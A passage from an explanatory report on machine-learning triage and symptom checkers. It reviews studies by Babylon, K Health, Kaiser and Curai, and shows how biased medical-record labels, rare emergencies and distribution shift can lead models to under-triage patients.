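A model can learn the urgency level directly, without first identifying a disease. Babylon's researchers tried this in *Learning Medical Triage from Clinicians Using Deep Q-Learning* (Buchard, Bouvier and colleagues, 2020), while the company's live service still used a hand-built network. Doctors wrote 1,374 vignettes. Other clinicians, about three per vignette on average, then rated the urgency of each as immediate, within a couple of hours, not urgent, or self-care.

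In Q-learning, a model learns by trial and error to predict the reward that each possible action will bring. Here the model began each vignette with one fact. It could then choose an urgency level, which ended the case, or ask for another fact from the vignette. Because these facts were selected at random, the model learned when to stop asking but not what to ask.

The reward for each level was the number of clinicians who had chosen it, divided by the number who had chosen the most popular level. Suppose two clinicians said "within a couple of hours", one said "immediate" and one said "not urgent". The rewards would be 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and self-care would get 0. In this example, advice that is one level too low gets the same reward as advice that is one level too high. Babylon's 2018 engine explicitly weighed the harm of under-triage, but this model could learn caution only from the clinicians'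 votes. The researchers tried rewards that balanced safety against appropriateness, and found that rewards based on the votes worked better.

The votes said nothing about when to stop, so the researchers gave asking a value of its own:

value of asking = (1 − q) + q × q′,

where q is the value of the best urgency level now and q′ its value after one more fact. If these values are read as probabilities of being right, the formula gives the chance that the present choice is wrong or the next one is right. With q at 0.6 and q′ at 0.8, asking is worth 0.88, which is more than 0.6, so the model asks. With q at 0.95 and q′ at 0.8, asking is worth only 0.81, so it stops and gives its advice.

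A learned stopping rule can cause under-triage by ending the interview too soon. When the researchers tried a different formula, the model stopped after an average of 1.4 questions instead of 13.3, and the share of its advice that was safe fell from 93% to 86%. The version that asked more questions often seems to have continued after collecting every fact available, since the vignettes contained only about seven facts each on average, although the researchers say it needed less evidence than the clinicians.

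| | Appropriate | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, 126 test cases | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Learned model, cross-validation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Clinicians | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Always "not urgent" | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Random choice | 0.39 | 0.74 |

On the 126 test cases, the model appears to match the clinicians. In cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with different vignettes held back each time, it falls slightly below them, and its safety score ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 depending on the vignettes held back.

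The fourth row shows that the scoring was lenient. Telling every patient "not urgent" counts as safe in 75% of the 126 test cases, because advice is scored as safe if at least one clinician chose an urgency level that low. It counts as unsafe only in the other 31 or so cases, where every clinician wanted the patient seen within hours.

Emergencies were even rarer. About 9% of the clinicians' decisions were "immediate", or roughly 11 test cases. A model with a safety score of 0.93 makes about nine unsafe decisions, so it could under-triage nine of the 11 emergencies and handle every other case safely. Nothing suggests that Babylon's model did this badly, but the paper gives no results by urgency level that would rule it out.

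The comparison with clinicians also favours the model. Suppose three clinicians call a case immediate and a fourth calls it not urgent. If the model's output is "not urgent", it counts as safe and appropriate because it matches the fourth clinician's answer. But the researchers scored each clinician only against the others, so the fourth clinician's identical answer counts as unsafe. The clinicians score 75% for safety on this vignette, while the model scores 100% for any answer except self-care.

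A reviewer can still see which facts the model received and which triage level it returned, but cannot check which illnesses the advice accounts for, because the model does not represent diseases.

### Replacing the whole system with an LLM

An LLM can read the user's words, ask the questions and give the advice without a separate knowledge base. Developers can still write instructions for it and read its conversations, including any reasons it gives, but they no longer have a list of rules or links to check before patients use it.

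One new kind of error is inconsistency. The Swedish checker always gives the same advice for the same answers, but an LLM may advise two people differently because they worded the same symptoms differently. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* lists inconsistent recommendations among the risks of such tools, along with missed urgent cases and needless escalation. In Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), a quarter of Americans said they used AI chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

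### K Health's system in a working clinic

K Health's later system, used at the US virtual clinic Cedars-Sinai Connect, combines several of these options. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat before a video visit. Models that K Health trained on records from a telehealth clinic, supplemented with hand-written rules, then offer the doctor suggestions for a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared these suggestions with the doctors' decisions in 461 visits in the summer of 2024 (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*).

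Experienced doctors rated the system's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the system's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating doctors' decisions potentially harmful. The uncertainty ranges for these two rates overlap widely (1.4% to 5.2% and 2.9% to 7.3%), so the difference in harm rates may be due to chance.

The study is less informative about triage than about treatment, because it excluded the visits where urgency was hardest to judge. When the model estimates a mid-range probability that a patient needs the emergency department, the system only suggests that the doctor consider sending them there and abstains from all other recommendations. The researchers excluded all 133 visits where this happened, about one in five of the 639 with complete records. They also included only respiratory, urinary, vaginal,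 eye and dental complaints, for which earlier work had shown high accuracy. A patient whose main complaint was chest or abdominal pain would not have been in the study.

The reviewers gave reasons for their ratings in 111 visits where they rated the system and the doctor differently and judged at least one of the two decisions inadequate or potentially harmful. In 15.2% of these visits, the main reason was that the doctor had failed to refer a patient for in-person care. In 5.9%, it was that the system had failed to do so, and in 8.0%, that the system had needlessly referred a patient to the emergency department. Some of the system's advantage may therefore come from sending more people to hospital.

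Zeltzer and colleagues conclude that the system seemed better than doctors at identifying critical red flags. The counts of overlooked risk factors and red flags give this little support, since the doctor did worse in about five visits and the system in three. One of the system's misses involved a patient with a history of heart failure who had a cough at night and trouble breathing when lying down.

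The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the system. K Health funded the study, and its employees helped with the reviewing. Every patient also saw a doctor afterward, so the study cannot show what would have happened if patients had received only the system's advice. Doctors did better when a patient's story changed between the chat and the visit. The program had already finished its questions by then and could not take the change into account.

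Prospective evidence is thinner still, since none of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed tested a learned system.

### What health systems have adopted

Naved and Luo checked the websites of 647 American health systems for symptom checkers that anyone could use without logging in. According to their table, 49 had one, or 7.6%. (Their text says 50.) Their labels for the products give this breakdown:

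| Type | Products and number of health systems | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Clearstep 13, Ada 4, Orbita 1 | 18 |
| Hand-written rules | Self-care decisions 6, Bright.MD 4, Healthwise 2, Isabel 1 | 13 |
| Learned or statistical | Fabric 10, Buoy 1 | 11 |
| Depends on the engine behind it | Microsoft 7, six of them for COVID only | 7 |

Systems described as hybrid have quite different designs. Clearstep uses learned models to read and produce language, but its triage content comes from a doctor who co-wrote the telephone protocols that most American nurse lines use. Orbita turns Isabel's hand-written triage into a conversation. Ada uses a Bayesian network based on knowledge that doctors compiled and reviewed. Fabric makes more use of machine learning, with a random forest trained on patient records that its clinicians labelled. In 2024, then, most of the health systems with a public checker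 still relied on medical knowledge that people had written down.

A survey like this would often miss newer products because patients reach them through a login. Novant Health adopted K Health's AI assistant PatientGPT in 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Novant Health Partners with K Health*). Atlantic Health put the same assistant into its patient portal (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*). Tampa General Hospital plans to use K Health's AI to collect symptoms before visits, starting in early 2027 (Shryock, 2026, *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps*).

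Some machine learning tools that aren't symptom checkers also affect triage. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 36% of health systems in a 2026 survey had AI that drafts replies to patients' messages. If a patient writes about a new symptom, the draft can amount to triage advice. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went straight to a triage nurse by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures the nurses' workload. Clinicians would have to review the calls that no longer went straight to a nurse to find out whether the agent under-triaged anyone.

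## What medical records and clinicians' decisions fail to teach

A machine learning model learns medicine from training cases. Each case has a label giving the correct answer, which may be a diagnosis, an urgency level, or what happened to the patient later. Medical records supply all three in huge numbers, but hospitals keep records to treat and bill people, and gaps in those records can lead a model to give unsafe advice.

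### People, symptoms and outcomes missing from the record

In *The accuracy vs. coverage trade-off in patient-facing diagnosis models*, Kannan, Fries and colleagues (2019), from the health company Curai and Stanford University, turned ordinary medical records into training cases. They searched Stanford's primary care records for patients with a given diagnosis and used a program to extract the symptoms from the doctor's note on the first visit. If the patient did not return within 30 days, they counted the illness as resolved and kept the diagnosis as the label.

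Suppose a doctor attributes a man's chest discomfort to acid reflux, and three days later he has a heart attack. If an ambulance takes him to a hospital outside the Stanford system, or he dies at home, Stanford's records show no return visit, and his symptoms enter the training data as a resolved case of reflux. If he returns to Stanford, the researchers' rules exclude the reflux case because a different disease appeared within 30 days. Either way, the training data never link his original symptoms to a heart attack. With enough cases like his, the model will recommend an antacid to people with similar symptoms instead of sending them to emergency care.

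Medical records leave out people who never saw a doctor. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, point out that the medical literature mostly describes patients who reached an emergency department or clinic, and that no comparable data exist on people who type their symptoms into a website. Omitting people who recovered at home makes a symptom look more dangerous than it is, while omitting those who died at home has the opposite effect.

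Even a complete visit leaves most symptoms unrecorded. Kannan and colleagues' cases had an average of about 15 findings marked present and 8 marked absent, with the rest unknown. A doctor who has already decided that the problem is a muscle strain may not write down that the patient was a little breathless.

Blanks in medical records can also mislead a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) studied 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 91% had a recorded heart rate of zero, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. Its model also rated patients without a urea blood test as lower risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for someone who looks well. In these records, a blank often means that a clinician saw the patient and wasn't worried. No clinician has seen a chatbot user who leaves a blank, so a model that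 treats the two kinds of blank alike will be too reassuring.

### Visits and billing codes as labels

A visit shows where a patient went, which may not be where the patient should have gone. In the American study described earlier, about half of the people whom a tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit in the next two days. If developers used visits as labels, they would label all of these people as able to stay at home. Some may have stayed away because of the cost or the distance, and the model would learn to advise similar patients to stay at home.

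Over-triage can reinforce itself. In a Dutch study that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 60% of over-triaged users said they intended to follow the advice. If they did, and a developer trained the next version on where users sought care, visits caused by the tool's false alarms would count as evidence that those symptoms need a doctor.

Medical records usually list diagnoses as billing codes, which Kannan and colleagues explain are poor substitutes for diagnoses. The same ear infection can be recorded under any of four codes, and a single disease can look quite different from one code to another. They had medical experts select the codes that fitted the typical form of each disease. For pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, they left out the code for cases caused by rheumatic fever. This gives the model cleaner examples, but someone with an unusual form of a disease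 will resemble nothing in its training data.

### Errors in clinicians' urgency labels

Urgency levels chosen by clinicians seem the natural label for triage, since the chatbot must also judge urgency. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) checked such labels by comparing the level the nurse chose with the care each patient went on to need, using 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California from 2016 to 2020. The index has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent, and more than 70% of American emergency departments use it.

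Researchers classed 32.2% of visits as mis-triaged, with 28.9% rated too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of patients who turned out to need critical treatment, so a model that copied the nurses perfectly would miss the same third.

Some of this is hindsight, because the comparison assumes that the nurse could have known what each patient would need. The researchers also considered only about a third of the under-triaged visits to be meaningfully under-triaged. But the errors were not random, which matters more for training, because a model with enough cases can average out random mistakes but will learn to repeat consistent ones. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged, and people who took insulin or certain other diabetes drugs were 30% more likely than those who did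 not. A model trained on records of later treatment could learn to flag the diabetic patients.

Newer studies find similar problems in other groups. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, examined 418,025 emergency stays at one American centre. Patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times the risk of death or early intensive care of patients aged 18 to 64 at the same urgency levels. A model trained on those levels would treat an 85-year-old and a 40-year-old at the same level as equally safe, although the older patient is at higher risk. The Kaiser study found less under-triage among the over-80s than among young adults, but it judged need largely by the treatment patients received, and very old patients may not receive intensive treatment however ill they are. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency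 Department* reports that among children who came for behavioural health, 57.1% of visits were over-triaged, 8.5% were under-triaged and about a third were triaged appropriately.

Developers could replace the nurse's level with one computed from the patient's later treatment, as the Kaiser researchers did, but this creates new errors. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, bleeding around the brain, or aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), and classed 36.7% of them as under-triaged. Two of the researchers checked a sample of records and agreed with fewer than half of the "over-triaged" labels. Some of those patients had heart attacks that ambulance crews had already diagnosed. They passed through the emergency department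 so quickly that they received no critical treatment there, so their records wrongly suggested that they had not needed urgent care.

The speed of treatment can change the label too. If a heart attack patient triaged at level 2 is taken within an hour to the room where doctors reopen blocked arteries, the method counts the patient as under-triaged, because treatment that fast implies level 1. If the same patient waits 70 minutes, the method counts level 2 as correct.

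### Illnesses that nobody tested for

A record can contain a heart attack only if somebody looked for one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors test some patients for heart attack needlessly and fail to test others who need it, partly because they give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. Invented numbers show what this does to training data:

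| | Chest pain | Jaw ache and fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heart attacks | 50 | 20 |
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 100, chosen at random |
| Heart attacks found | 50 | 2 |
| Rate in the records | 5% | 0.2% |

The true rate in the second group is 2%, which is above the 1% threshold from the earlier example, so all 1,000 should go to hospital. A model trained on these records would put their risk at 0.2% and send them home. The doctors found two of the 20 heart attacks, whereas the model would find none. In an earlier paper, *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned that badly measured health data can lead models to repeat and even magnify existing errors. Testing the model on other records from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because undiagnosed heart attacks are missing from those records too.

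One partial remedy is to ask experts what would probably have happened. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients whose hearts had stopped. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn treatment or another fatal complication had occurred, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery.

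Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different estimates for patients whose outcomes were unknown. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. They note that the same problem arises when triage decides who gets a test. A panel of doctors could estimate the risk of untested patients with jaw ache, but doctors who tend to overlook such patients in person may also overlook them when reading their cases.

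### How treatment hides danger: the asthma case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The project also tested a program that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

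Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients. A later paper, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and see a doctor sooner.

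In an invented example, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with asthma under standard care, but intensive care lowers the rate for patients with asthma to 6%. If the hospital routinely gives them intensive care, its records will correctly show death rates of 10% and 6%. Those rates describe deaths after the hospital's usual treatment, but the project needed to know which patients could safely go without that treatment. A model that kept people with asthma out of hospital because of the 6% rate would expose them to a risk of death of 20% or more.

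The team could have corrected how the neural networks handled asthma, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they chose not to use the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team instead used logistic regression, a simpler model in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

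Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to one of the project's datasets. It showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

In triage, this can happen to any red flag that already brings fast care. The Kaiser hospitals have a protocol for rapid heart tracings, and the typical heart attack patient had a tracing ordered in under five minutes, whatever urgency level the nurse had chosen. If developers label cases by whether the patient later died or needed intensive care, chest pain will look safer than it would be in someone who stayed at home. The model could then rate symptoms as less urgent because hospitals treat them well.

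The urgency levels that clinicians assign are less prone to this error. The project's doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and would presumably have labelled pneumonia patients with asthma as urgent. A developer who has both urgency levels and outcomes can therefore look for groups of patients in which the two do not match, and ask doctors why.

### Why rare emergencies vanish

A triage tool must not miss aortic dissection, for example. When the tear is close to the heart, the death rate is 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin, according to studies that Sax and colleagues cite. Yet if 20 of 100,000 training records are dissections, a model that never suggests the disease loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

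Real data can be even sparser. The 21 Kaiser hospitals diagnosed 480 dissections in about 5.3 million adult visits over five years, or roughly 9 per 100,000 visits. Only 47.9% of those patients came in with chest pain. In a set of 20 cases, about ten patients would report chest pain and the other ten something else, which is very little to learn from. A symptom that occurs in 5% of dissections has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the 20.

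Developers often remove rare diseases before training. Kannan and colleagues excluded very rare ones, and SmartTriage's developers dropped diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases.

**Weighting errors by harm** is one way to keep a rare emergency in view. Training normally adjusts a model to make its total error as small as possible. With weights, the total becomes

total error = Σ w(true condition) × error on that case,

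where w is larger for conditions that are more dangerous to miss. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 records share a pattern of sudden, severe pain, and 10 of those 500 are dissections. Counting all errors equally, the model does best to ignore the pattern and be wrong 10 times instead of 490. The harm values from the earlier heart attack example reverse this:

| Advice for the 500 | Errors | Total harm |
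|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 10 missed dissections | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 |
| Go to hospital | 490 needless visits | 490 × 10 = 4,900 |

Giving dissection records a heavy weight leads to 49 needless visits for each dissection caught. It also magnifies label errors, because one record wrongly labelled as a dissection counts as much as 100 ordinary records. Kannan and colleagues gave all errors equal weight, but wrote that weights would ideally reflect the harm of missing an urgent disease.

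A developer can also lower the probability at which the model raises the alarm, without changing its training. This threshold matters even when the probabilities are accurate. *Development and validation of a machine learning risk prediction model* describes a model for asthma attacks whose predicted risks closely matched how often attacks occurred, but which flagged only 30% of the patients who went on to have one. Its developers note that users could move the threshold to suit how harmful each kind of error is. Moving it won't help with a disease that was missing from the training data.

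**Oversampling** means showing the model rare cases more often. Kannan and colleagues gave every disease 3,000 training examples, repeating cases of diseases that had fewer and leaving out cases of diseases that had more. If a disease had only 30 records, each patient would appear about 100 times. The copies add no new information. If several of the 30 happened to have a cold, the model may take a runny nose for a sign of the disease. Leaving out cases of common diseases also loses some of their variety. Oversampling also makes rare diseases look as likely as common ones, so developers must correct the model's probabilities before using them to weigh harms.

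### Coverage against accuracy

Kannan and colleagues measured how much better a model looks when diseases are left out. Their full dataset held 79,355 patients and 164 diseases. They first trained models on only the 39 diseases that appear in the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit of symptom checkers, then added 100 other diseases in steps. They tested every model on the same cases, which were the vignettes and a later set of Stanford records with the same 39 diseases.

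As the number of diseases grew, the share of test cases in which the model ranked the right disease first fell from 49.6% to 33% on average. The share with the right disease in the top 20 fell less, from 90.8% to 83.6%. Neural networks did no better than simple linear models.

Much of the narrow model's lead comes from the test, which includes nobody with any of the other 100 diseases. In real use, the model would be wrong about everyone who had one of them. If the broad model is right 33% of the time for all 139 diseases, the narrow model is more accurate overall only when more than two thirds of users have one of the 39 diseases it covers. An accuracy score therefore means little unless the maker also reports how many diseases the model covers.

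None of this measures triage directly. A model that weighs harms can still give safe advice when it ranks the dangerous disease tenth, as long as it assigns that disease roughly the right probability. But it cannot account for a disease that its developers left out.

### Recognising a disease the model does not know

Like the hand-built network that lacked tetanus, an ordinary learned model gives an answer even when the patient has a disease it was not trained to diagnose. Open-set diagnosis means recognising such cases. Prabhu, Kannan and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, trained models to diagnose 160 very common diseases, then tested them on those and on 160 unfamiliar diseases chosen to be hard to tell from the first group. For example, the first group included a scaly patch caused by sun damage but not melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

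The simplest method rejects a case when the model's confidence in its best answer is too low. The researchers compared this with two methods that also train on a small number of cases from a further 160 diseases. One adds the answer "none of the above" and uses these cases as examples of it. The other trains the model to spread its probability evenly on these cases. The table shows how many of the known cases each method diagnosed correctly, depending on how many unfamiliar cases it mistook for a known disease.

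| Method | 10% of unfamiliar cases mistaken | 20% mistaken | 30% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 74.81% | 89.50% | 93.40% |
| "None of the above" | 79.25% | 92.30% | 95.75% |
| Even spread | 75.21% | 90.75% | 94.70% |

The extra answer worked best, but it also left many users with common diseases without a correct diagnosis. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users have an unfamiliar disease. At the strictest setting, the best method keeps 450 of them from getting a false diagnosis, but the other 50 still get one. It also fails to correctly diagnose about 1,970 of the 9,500 users with common diseases. In a related experiment that separated such failures by type, nearly all were rejections rather than wrong diagnoses. A rejected user is safe only if the chatbot then passes the case to a person or gives cautious advice.

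Real users would probably be harder to sort than the study's simulated patients. The researchers generated every case from a hand-built knowledge base of 830 diseases, giving each patient one disease and five to eight symptoms. A real user may have two illnesses and mention only one symptom of each.

### Under-represented groups

A model can also perform poorly on a disease it was trained to recognize if its data include few people like the patient. If it catches 90% of emergencies in most users but only 60% in a group that accounts for one emergency in 20, it still catches 88.5% overall.

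Researchers sometimes choose to leave patients out of the training data. Kannan and colleagues used only patients aged 18 to 50, to limit the influence of chronic illnesses. In the Kaiser study of heart attack, dissection and bleeding around the brain, about three quarters or more of the patients with each disease were over 50. A model trained only on patients aged 18 to 50 would have no examples of the people most likely to have these emergencies.

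Other patients are in the data, but under the wrong label. According to *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data*, doctors more often diagnose a stroke too late for treatment when the patient is a woman, Black, Hispanic, from a rural area, or an older person on Medicare. If doctors record the first visit as a migraine, a model will learn that such symptoms are less alarming in these groups.

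Whether this already affects the advice that women get about heart attacks is less clear than some reports suggest. On 13 October 2026, Yesil (2026), in *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage*, wrote that three checkers had given inconsistent urgency scores for identical symptoms. The source is Khan and Paasche-Orlow's audit, published five days earlier, and its results are more mixed. The two researchers entered four vignettes into Ada, Isabel and Docus AI, a checker that generates its answers as text. They entered each one as John and then as Jane, both in their forties. Two of the vignettes described heart attack symptoms:

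| Checker and measure | John, chest pressure | Jane, chest pressure | John, no chest pain | Jane, no chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel, rank of heart attack | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Docus AI, likelihood of heart attack or unstable angina | High | High | High | Moderate |
| Ada, probability of heart attack | 50% | 40% | 6% | 3% |

Isabel favoured John in one vignette and Jane in the other. The researchers report only one difference in urgency, which was in Docus AI's wording. In the case without chest pain, it called immediate care "crucial" for John and prompt evaluation "important" for Jane. Ada gave John and Jane the same urgency labels for the top diagnosis and for heart attack, and Isabel gives no separate urgency advice. The researchers ran each case once, always with John first, so chance or the order may explain some of the differences. They call the audit exploratory.

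The audit also does not show that learning from data caused the differences. Ada's network uses knowledge that doctors compiled, and the complaints about Babylon's chest pain advice also concerned a hand-built engine. A lower probability for women may be correct, but it becomes dangerous when it puts a patient below the threshold for urgent care. Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that this threshold should depend on the person's absolute risk, not on how that risk compares with a man's.

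*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* offers stronger evidence about one learned model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. The researchers swapped the patient's gender in 50 real hospital notes and ran 10,000 prompts. The model's diagnostic accuracy differed between the male and female versions of 11 notes (22%). It was lower for women in several important conditions, including coronary artery disease. But with so many repetitions, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

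Learned tools may also narrow such gaps. A sub-analysis of a randomised trial, presented in August 2026 as *Artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support may reduce sex disparities in suspected ACS*, points that way for tools that advise clinicians. (ACS, or acute coronary syndrome, covers heart attacks and unstable angina.)

### What an expert can add without data

Hand-built knowledge rests on the same patchy literature. Khan and Paasche-Orlow note that clinical trials have included far fewer women than men, which makes any statement about women's symptoms less precise, whether a doctor or a program derives it. Hand-built knowledge also reflects the habits of the experts who supply it. If doctors give chest pain too much weight when they order tests, they may do the same when they estimate probabilities for a network.

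An expert can add a disease to a knowledge-based chatbot even when there are no data on it. For example, a doctor can add aortic dissection to a Bayesian network by estimating the probabilities the network needs. Writing a red-flag rule, such as "sudden, tearing pain in the chest or back means emergency", takes even less work. The estimates may be poor, but the disease is now included in the calculation, and another doctor can find the estimates and dispute them.

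Developers can also use expert knowledge to simulate training cases for diseases that the records lack, as Prabhu and colleagues did for their whole experiment. A model trained on such cases can learn to recognise a dissection without training on a real one. It will also learn any mistakes in the experts' estimates, and these mistakes will be harder to find in the model than in the knowledge base.

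## What happens when users differ from the training data

A model that has learned all it can from its training cases can still give unsafe advice to users who differ from the patients in those cases. This mismatch is known as distribution shift. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out that collecting more data from the same source doesn't correct it. Testing the model on held-back records from the same hospital doesn't reveal it, because those records describe similar patients.

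### Three kinds of shift

The table uses the standard technical names, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines formally.

| What changes | Technical name | What stays the same | Triage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Covariate shift | The chance of each disease, given the inputs | A model trained on doctors' notes receives users' own words |
| How common each disease is | Prior shift or label shift | How often each disease causes each symptom | A model trained on hospital patients advises people at home |
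| The link between symptoms and disease | Concept shift | Nothing a developer can count on | A new infection spreads, or a new treatment changes who becomes seriously ill |

Models learn the right answers only for inputs like those in their training data, so they can make mistakes when users describe symptoms differently. For example, a user might type "I get puffed on the stairs" where a doctor would write "dyspnoea on exertion". The danger is the same, but a model trained only on the doctor's phrase may miss it.

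The link between a disease and its symptoms can change quickly, as it did with COVID-19. *Comparative Study of Audiovestibular Symptoms between Early and Late Variants of COVID-19* found that the odds of an infected person losing their sense of smell were a quarter as high with the omicron variant as with earlier ones, while a sore throat and a runny nose were much more common. Fever was no longer a dependable sign either, since only about 30% of omicron cases in England's contact-tracing data reported one, according to *Comparative symptomatology of infection with SARS-CoV-2 variants Omicron (B.1.1.529) and Delta (B.1.617.2)*. Treatment and prevention can also change the link between a disease and its outcomes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the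 risk of death afterwards.

### Correcting for a change in frequency

If only the frequency of a disease has changed, a developer can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it:

new odds = model's odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds).

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give a version of this formula, which follows from Bayes' rule.

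Suppose a developer trains a model on visitors to a general health website, 1% of whom have a certain heart condition. A hospital then offers the model to its cardiac patients, 10% of whom have the condition. From one patient's answers, the model estimates a 0.5% chance that the patient has it.

| | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | 1% | 0.0101 |
| Frequency in use | 10% | 0.1111 |
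| Model's output | 0.5% | 0.0050 |
| Corrected output | 5.2% | 0.0050 × 11 = 0.055 |

The model sends this patient home under the 1% threshold for hospital advice used in the earlier heart attack example, although the patient's true risk is above 5%. Among 1,000 patients with the same answers, about 52 would have the condition and be wrongly sent home.

A model trained on patients among whom a disease is common will over-triage users among whom it is rare. If 10% of the training patients had the disease and 1% of the users do, an output of 5% should be about 0.5%, and the model sends people to hospital needlessly. Over-triage is less dangerous than under-triage, and a chatbot trained on hospital records will make this mistake more often. But a disease can also become more common after the chatbot's release, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses an outbreak as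 its example of when a model's outputs should change.

The estimate of the new frequency doesn't have to be exact. In the worked example, going to hospital is the right advice for this patient if more than about 2% of users have the condition, so a developer who guessed 5% when the true figure was 10% would still get the advice right. But even a rough estimate can be hard to make, because a chatbot's owner rarely learns what conditions its users had.

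The correction also requires sound initial probabilities. If the model's 0.5% was wrong for the website's visitors, multiplying its odds by 11 gives another wrong number. A disease missing from the training data has no odds to multiply. A developer also cannot apply the formula to a model that returns only an urgency level.

A less obvious failure occurs when the disease looks different in the new group. The formula assumes that the disease causes the same symptoms equally often everywhere, but people at home may be at an earlier stage of an illness than people in hospital. Doctors call this problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in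 people with higher pressure. Starting from a 10% chance of disease, the same result should raise it to 65% in the first group and 30% in the second. Adjusting the starting frequency does not correct for this difference in the multiplier. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a wider pattern across a large sample of diagnostic studies, with tests tending to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity where the disease is more common.

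A drop in sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a model detects, can reveal that more than the disease's frequency has changed. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) moved a model from data with laboratory-confirmed diabetes to a survey with self-reported diabetes. The share of people who had diabetes fell from 18.5% to 13.3%, and sensitivity fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A lower frequency alone would not have changed sensitivity, which is calculated only from people who have the disease. The prior correction would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

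### The 2018 Curai experiment

Ravuri and colleagues, at Curai, tested what happens when a model has less information in use than in training. They began with a hand-built knowledge base derived from Internist-1, a diagnosis program for doctors. For each link between a finding and a disease, medical experts had scored from 1 to 5 how strongly the finding suggests the disease and how often people with the disease have the finding. Fever, for example, is common in alcoholic hepatitis but hardly suggests it, because many other diseases cause fever.

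An expert system turns these scores into points. A disease gains points for findings that suggest it and loses points for expected findings that the patient lacks and for findings that it cannot explain. It loses more points for unexplained chest pain than for an unexplained headache.

The researchers also used the knowledge base to generate simulated patients. Their simulator picked a disease, then the patient's age, sex and risk factors, and then chose at random whether the patient had each of the other findings, from the most to the least frequent. It also favoured findings that tend to occur together, such as fever and chills. This produced 400,000 cases covering 250 diseases. The team trained a neural network on most of them and kept the rest for testing.

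The table shows how often the network, the expert system and plain probabilistic inference each ranked the correct disease first. Plain probabilistic inference combines the knowledge base's frequencies as if the findings were independent.

| Method | Test cases with laboratory results | Test cases without them |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 0.90 | 0.71 |
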